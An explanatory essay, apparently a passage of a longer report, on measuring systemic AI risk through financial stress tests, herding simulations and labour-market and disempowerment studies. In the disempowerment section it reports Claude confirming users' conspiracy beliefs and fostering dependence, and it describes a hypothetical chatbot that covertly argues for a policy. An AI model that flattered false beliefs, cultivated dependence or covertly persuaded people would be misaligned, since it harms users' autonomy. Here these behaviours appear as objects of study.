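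They also conclude that monitoring can't reduce the risk of irreversible shared failures, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. The conclusion about monitoring follows directly from their assumption that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible action. Monitoring may work if, for example, a bank can hold an agent's payment for an hour before sending it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call calibration to real data the central open problem.

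### Central banks' tests of AI

Meng and Chen also propose an AI stress test for the financial system. Regulators would give many firms' AI systems the same misleading signal, measure how similar the systems are, and count the further losses their reactions cause. Firms whose models were highly correlated with other firms' models would have to hold more capital.

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee similarly recommended AI-specific stress tests, and criticised the Bank of England for its "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026). She wrote that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It was also adding AI scenarios to tests of whether financial firms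 can withstand cyberattacks and other disruptions.

The Bank's most relevant work for multipolar risk is a set of simulations to test whether AI traders would herd, meaning buy or sell together. It is collaborating on these with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes how the researchers will put language-model portfolio managers into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the language models interpret news, divide up their money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more alike.

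BIS lists the project as ongoing and gives no results on its project page. In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described it as work in progress. The project has therefore provided no evidence yet on whether AI traders herd.

Researchers at the European Central Bank used other simulations to compare language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. If this holds in real markets, regulators need to know both how many firms use AI and which kind they use.

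Breeden returned to the herding simulations in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at an ECB conference in June. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the central banks are also considering whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a crash. A switch that stopped only AI traders might make severe losses worse. Rules that slowed some trading had this effect in Meng and Chen's simulation, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders could not replace them. It would therefore make sense to simulate such a switch before relying on it.

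For now, finance has few autonomous agents to compare with any simulation. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth AI survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support human decisions. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers agents to be in limited use so far in the most important financial functions.

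### How well the analogy holds

The methods carry over to AI fairly easily, but the data mostly do not:

| Tool | Data in its original field | Equivalent for AI agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Balance sheets and losses in past crises | What agents can do, and how often they fail under the same shock | Few past failures, and frequent new models |
| Contagion model | Debts between banks, and each bank's capital | Which agents and firms depend on which models and tools, and what backups they have | No common register |
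| Reproduction number | Infections traced from person to person | Message logs and rates of compliance | Logs belong to many companies |

Financial supervisors can also demand information that a firm would prefer to keep private, but they only partly use this power over AI suppliers. Under British rules, the Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a critical third party, which brings its services to financial firms under regulators' oversight. In April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, Breeden wrote that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Yet the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

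Existing laws can also use the wrong measure of systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) objects that a smaller model could do more damage if it is deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. In a contagion model, the risk from an AI system depends on how many other systems would fail if it did, and training compute doesn't measure that.

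Regulators could start with banks. They could ask each bank which model every important agent uses, who supplies it, what the agent may do without approval, and how the bank would manage if the model failed. Business Quarter notes that financial institutions will in any case need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A register of the banks' answers would cover only one industry, but it would show whether a wider one was practical.

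Better data would not guarantee a good test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought American mortgages and guaranteed them to investors, had their own regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. In the 2000s, it regularly tested whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. Both were still passing in early 2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually provided about $190 billion to keep them solvent.

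The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later examined why the test had failed. OFHEO never updated its model of mortgage defaults while the test was in force, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. Errors like these compound each other. The bank in the first example passed with a loss of $3 billion, but if borrowers defaulted on 12% of its loans instead of 6%, and it recovered a quarter of what they owed instead of half, it would lose $9 billion, which is more than all its capital.

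OFHEO had detailed records of mortgages, decades of data on defaults and the legal power to set capital requirements. A regulator of AI agents would have much less information about systems that change much faster, so it would have to re-estimate its risk model far more often. It should also test scenarios well outside past experience, since AI has had no equivalent of the 2008 crisis. A standard test might make a monoculture worse if every firm chose the one AI model known to pass it.

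### Cascades and slow loss of influence

All three tools start with an event. A stress test needs a scenario, a contagion model needs a first failure, and the reproduction number describes what happens after a first infection. The tools therefore suit risks that spread as cascades. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, defined systemic risk this way, as the probability of cumulative losses from an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

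Other risks have no such event. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts a sudden blackout in an electricity grid run by AI with slow erosion, such as growing political polarisation on social media. Gradual disempowerment is also slow. A company that replaces its staff with AI may become more profitable, and a government that does so may save money. Both could pass every stress test while people lost influence over them, because nothing would fail and no losses would spread from one institution to another.

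The reproduction number could describe how the use of AI spreads, if each company that automates leads more than one competitor to follow. But it only measures how fast something spreads, so a harmless accounting tool and a system that replaces a ministry's officials could have the same number. Researchers would still need a separate measure of how much influence people lose with each adoption.

Repeated stress tests might detect one part of the slow process, the loss of people's ability to manage without AI. Meng and Chen argue that investors' judgement deteriorates when they rely on AI. In their simulation, the market took about eight years to become dependent on similar AI systems and more than 15 years to recover after the pressure to use AI had gone. They recommend quarterly AI "fire drills" and tests of whether staff can override the systems.

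A ministry could hold the same kind of drill by switching off its AI for a day each year and recording how much of the work its officials completed. If the share fell from 80% to 40% over five years, the ministry would have clear evidence of growing dependence, even if its AI had never failed. The drills could reveal the declining resilience in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario before a crisis did. But they would not detect whether officials who could still do the work had lost any say in what the ministry decides.

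## Measuring AI's effects on society from observational data

Researchers can use records of what has already happened, such as payrolls and chat logs, as well as drills and stress tests, which create an event and measure the response. The records describe real people and employers, so they avoid many of the doubts about simulations. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people without AI, so researchers need a comparison group that AI affected less.

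Most of this research concerns jobs, partly because governments and payroll companies already count them. Jobs also matter to the argument for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence partly because employers stop needing them.

### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies use some version of a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group:

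estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose a country has 100 translators and 100 gardeners. A recession removes five jobs from each occupation, and AI removes another ten translator jobs. The estimate of AI's effect is the change in translators minus the change in gardeners, or (85 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −10. This is exactly AI's effect, because the subtraction cancels anything that affected both groups equally.

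This works only under certain assumptions:

- Without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived.
- Employers did not react early. If they stopped hiring translators because they expected better AI, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect.
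- What happens to one group doesn't affect the other. In other words, there is no interference.

The last assumption is often false for a whole economy. Suppose there is no recession, AI removes ten translators' jobs, and six of those translators become gardeners:

| | Translators | Gardeners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After AI | 90 | 106 | 196 |
| Change | −10 | +6 | −4 |

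The estimate is −10 − 6 = −16, although total employment fell by only four. It counts the six people who found new work twice, first as jobs lost in translation and again as growth in gardening, as if gardening had been growing anyway. If all ten had become gardeners, the estimate would have been −20, even though total employment would not have fallen.

Interference can also hide harm. Suppose that none of the ten translators finds work, and that they stop paying for gardening, so six gardeners lose their jobs. The estimate is then −10 − (−6) = −4, although total employment fell by 16. In both cases the estimate correctly describes how translators fared *relative* to gardeners, but it does not measure AI's effect on the whole society.

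### Young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

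Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost their jobs.

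The 19% figure is not the share of these young people whom AI has put out of work. Of every 100 jobs this age group held at the start, 57 were in exposed occupations. Those 57 became about 51, while the other 43 became about 47, so the total fell only from 100 to 98. If every occupation would have grown by 10% without AI, there would now be 110 jobs, and AI has reduced the total by 12. If none would have grown, and the extra jobs in less exposed occupations went to people whom AI had kept out of exposed ones, AI has reduced the total by two.

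Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups. That is only partly reassuring, because payroll data don't record a switch when a graduate who can't get hired as a programmer becomes an electrician.

The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, though by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier relative position. The researchers found that young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work reduced this to 15 points. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 20-point fall to a 1-point rise.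 Education might be a rival explanation, or AI might affect occupations with many graduates more because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.

The age pattern is still the best reason to suspect AI. Higher interest rates or a tech slump should also have hurt 40-year-old programmers, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and note that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll records.

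*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, also found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms. Hiring can fall without any loss of jobs if fewer workers leave. A firm that loses and replaces 150 workers a year instead of 200 hires 50 fewer people but has just as many staff, although the drop in hiring is still bad for someone looking for a first job.

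Firms that use AI are hard to compare with firms that don't, because firms choose whether to adopt it. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms grew after adopting AI between 2017 and 2020, and that even occupations thought to be replaceable by AI expanded. But the adopters were also larger and more productive than other firms. If they grew by taking customers from rivals, employment could have risen at every firm with AI while falling in the country as a whole.

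Canadian data provide less reason to blame AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations both exposed and unexposed to AI. The study could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study of the fall in youth hiring found little sign that AI had caused it, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In Denmark, effects on employment were below 1%, according to *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025).

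The American and French studies agree on a relative fall in the hiring of young people. None of these studies found a fall in total employment that it could attribute to AI, though AI may still have had an effect. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, because AI is too recent and firms still use it only modestly.

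### Exposure is not adoption

These results depend on how researchers decide which occupations are exposed. Most measures estimate what AI could do in an occupation. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, they leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone uses it.

Comparing occupations with high and low exposure to AI can understate the effect of using it, because some workers in the first group don't use AI and some in the second do. According to Statistics Canada figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 53.8% of workers in one highly exposed group, which includes doctors and engineers, used generative AI, compared with 14.2% in low-exposure occupations such as the skilled trades. If using AI lowered a worker's chance of having a job by ten percentage points, a comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only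 10 × (0.538 − 0.142), or about 4 points.

In the same exposed group, 39.1% of workers under 25 used AI, compared with 56.9% of those aged 25 to 54. AI could still be harming young workers, since a firm may need fewer juniors once its senior staff use AI. A worker's own use of AI is therefore a poor measure of how AI affects that worker.

Some researchers have tried to measure real use more closely by counting how many chatbot conversations relate to each occupation. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) tests whether it matters whose chatbot is counted, by running the same difference-in-differences analysis ten times on American census data from 2015 to 2024 and changing only the source of the conversations.

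The size of the estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. A standard increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data from Anthropic's consumer chatbot and by 0.22 points with the latest. When the researchers used Anthropic's business data instead, exposure seemed to raise employment.

The cause is that chatbot users are not representative of workers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of American jobs, while food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs. Yin and Ogut corrected for this by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. With Anthropic's data, the estimated effect shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more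 like the workforce, it shrank by 42% and remained significant.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 19% gap, which relies on GPT-4's ratings of tasks. It does weaken another result from the payroll study, that young people's employment fell most where workers use Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Chat logs also show whom AI helps better than whom it replaces, because a translator who has lost her job to AI no longer asks a chatbot for help with translations.

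Using several measures together helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), by the same two researchers, compared six exposure measures and got estimates that differed by a factor of eleven. One measure, based on the text of patents, gave the opposite sign. The researchers set it aside as a measure of something else and combined the other five into a single estimate, with a margin of only about 1.2% either way for the remaining disagreement. That margin covers only disagreement about exposure. The researchers' own test rejected parallel trends, and they do not present the result as AI's causal effect.

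### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

Even a perfect count of jobs would be only indirect evidence of how much influence people have. People could stay employed while more of the income went to whoever owns the data and computers, which is one outcome of the model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026). People could also stay employed but let AI make the decisions.

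*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of influence more directly, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

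A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who repeatedly asks for the exact words to send to a partner, and sends them, has let the AI make a personal decision, whether or not the message was good. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.

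| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted and acted on false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

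At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 cases. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later said the words were not really theirs. The researchers regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

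However, the count of severe cases could also be too high. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The model rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations as severe, which is 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors.

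Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. This fits Oberman's model of an AI adviser that gains approval by making its user dependent, and it is a concern for developers who train on user ratings. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

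According to the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if programmers let AI write all their code, the adoption figure would be the same whether they had lost control of their work or were building things they could never have built before.

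Sharma and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they rate what happens in a conversation instead of counting how much people use AI. They point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing any power. But their study has no comparison group, so it can't show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have thought it over alone or asked a domineering friend. The study also can't detect the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, because when an institution stops consulting people, there are no conversations to rate.

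The forum post suggests measures that would come closer. Researchers could interview people about how they use AI, or test whether users can predict what a system will do. They could also plant errors among an AI's recommendations and see whether the person who approves them notices. If officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors one year and six of 20 three years later, their approval would have become largely a formality, even if the ministry had used AI for the same share of its decisions throughout. A reply to the post points out that this test would miss cases where officials notice an error but do nothing because they fear being held liable.

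### What random assignment would add

Random assignment solves the problem of the missing comparison group. People who talk to chatbots about politics probably differ from people who don't, so a difference in their opinions could have many causes. If researchers assign chatbots to people by lottery, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

Suppose researchers recruit 20,000 people and give half of them a chatbot that covertly argues for an economic policy whenever the topic comes up. The other half get an ordinary chatbot. After three months, support for the policy is two percentage points higher in the first group.

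Such a result would be good evidence that a biased assistant cannot quietly reverse most of its users' opinions within a few months. Chat logs could not provide this evidence, because they contain the arguments but not what the same people would have believed without them.

The result would be less informative about what would happen if everyone used the same biased chatbot. The trial changes the chatbots of 10,000 people in a country where nearly everyone else's stay the same, so participants' friends, newspapers and political parties have little reason to change. If a whole electorate used the chatbot, people who had changed their minds could persuade others, or journalists could expose the bias and cause a backlash. The total effect could be larger or smaller than two points, or even in the opposite direction.

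A small effect can also matter more when it reaches everyone. If one voter in 100 switches sides, the gap between two parties changes by two points, which is enough to decide a close election. Three months is short compared with the years over which people might come to rely on AI for their opinions.

### Designs that could do better

**Randomising whole communities** deals with much of the interference. For example, researchers could take many separate towns, each with 100 translators and 100 gardeners, and give AI to the employers in a randomly chosen half. If AI displaces ten translators in each of those towns and six of them become gardeners there, the towns with AI end up with 196 jobs, while the others still have 200. The difference of −4 is the correct total effect only if people rarely commute between the towns and firms rarely compete across them.

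Researchers could also vary the share of firms that get AI, for example a quarter in some towns and three-quarters in others. Comparing the firms without AI in the two kinds of town would show how far the effects spread.

The main drawback of randomising whole towns is a smaller effective sample size. In a trial with 40 towns of 1,000 people, if 2% of the variation in the outcome is between towns, the 40,000 participants provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent people (40,000/(1 + 999 × 0.02)). Employers can also already buy AI, so researchers could randomise free access or training, but they would learn the effect of somewhat more AI rather than the effect of AI compared with none.

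**Staggered rollouts** are cheaper, because large organisations often introduce software one office at a time anyway. If a government draws lots for the order, the offices still waiting are a fair comparison group for those that have started. The analysis can easily go wrong, though. Suppose AI makes a benefits agency less responsive, and the share of citizens' appeals that succeed falls by two percentage points in an office's first year with AI and by two more in its second. Office A starts in 2027 and office B in 2028, so the rate falls by two points in both during 2028. An analyst who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that AI had no effect, although it had made appeals less likely to succeed in both offices.

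Analysts should therefore compare offices that have AI only with offices that don't have it yet. Once the last office starts using AI, there are none left to compare with, so analysts can't use a three-year rollout to measure an effect that takes 20 years to appear.

**Bounds** are useful when no experiment is possible. Researchers calculate the effect under every assumption they find plausible, instead of assuming parallel trends. In the first example with translators and gardeners, let g be the number of jobs each occupation would have gained without AI. There would have been 200 + 2g jobs instead of 196, so AI's effect is −4 − 2g. If g could be anything from 0 to 6, the effect is between −4 and −16. The difference-in-differences estimate is −16, the most pessimistic end of that range. If tax records showed that at least three of the six new gardeners were displaced translators, g could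 be at most 3, and the range would narrow to between −4 and −10. The same approach to the ADP data gave the range of two to 12 lost jobs per 100, and records that follow young people from college into work could narrow that range too.

None of these designs would detect effects that reach a whole country at once. If a national government stopped depending on income tax and paid less attention to voters as a result, it would neglect towns with and without AI alike, so comparing towns would not reveal the change. Researchers would have to compare countries, which are few, differ in many other ways and copy one another's policies. They would also need data from before the change, which can't be collected afterwards. While people still make most of the decisions, governments could start recording how often an official's objection or a citizen's appeal changes one.
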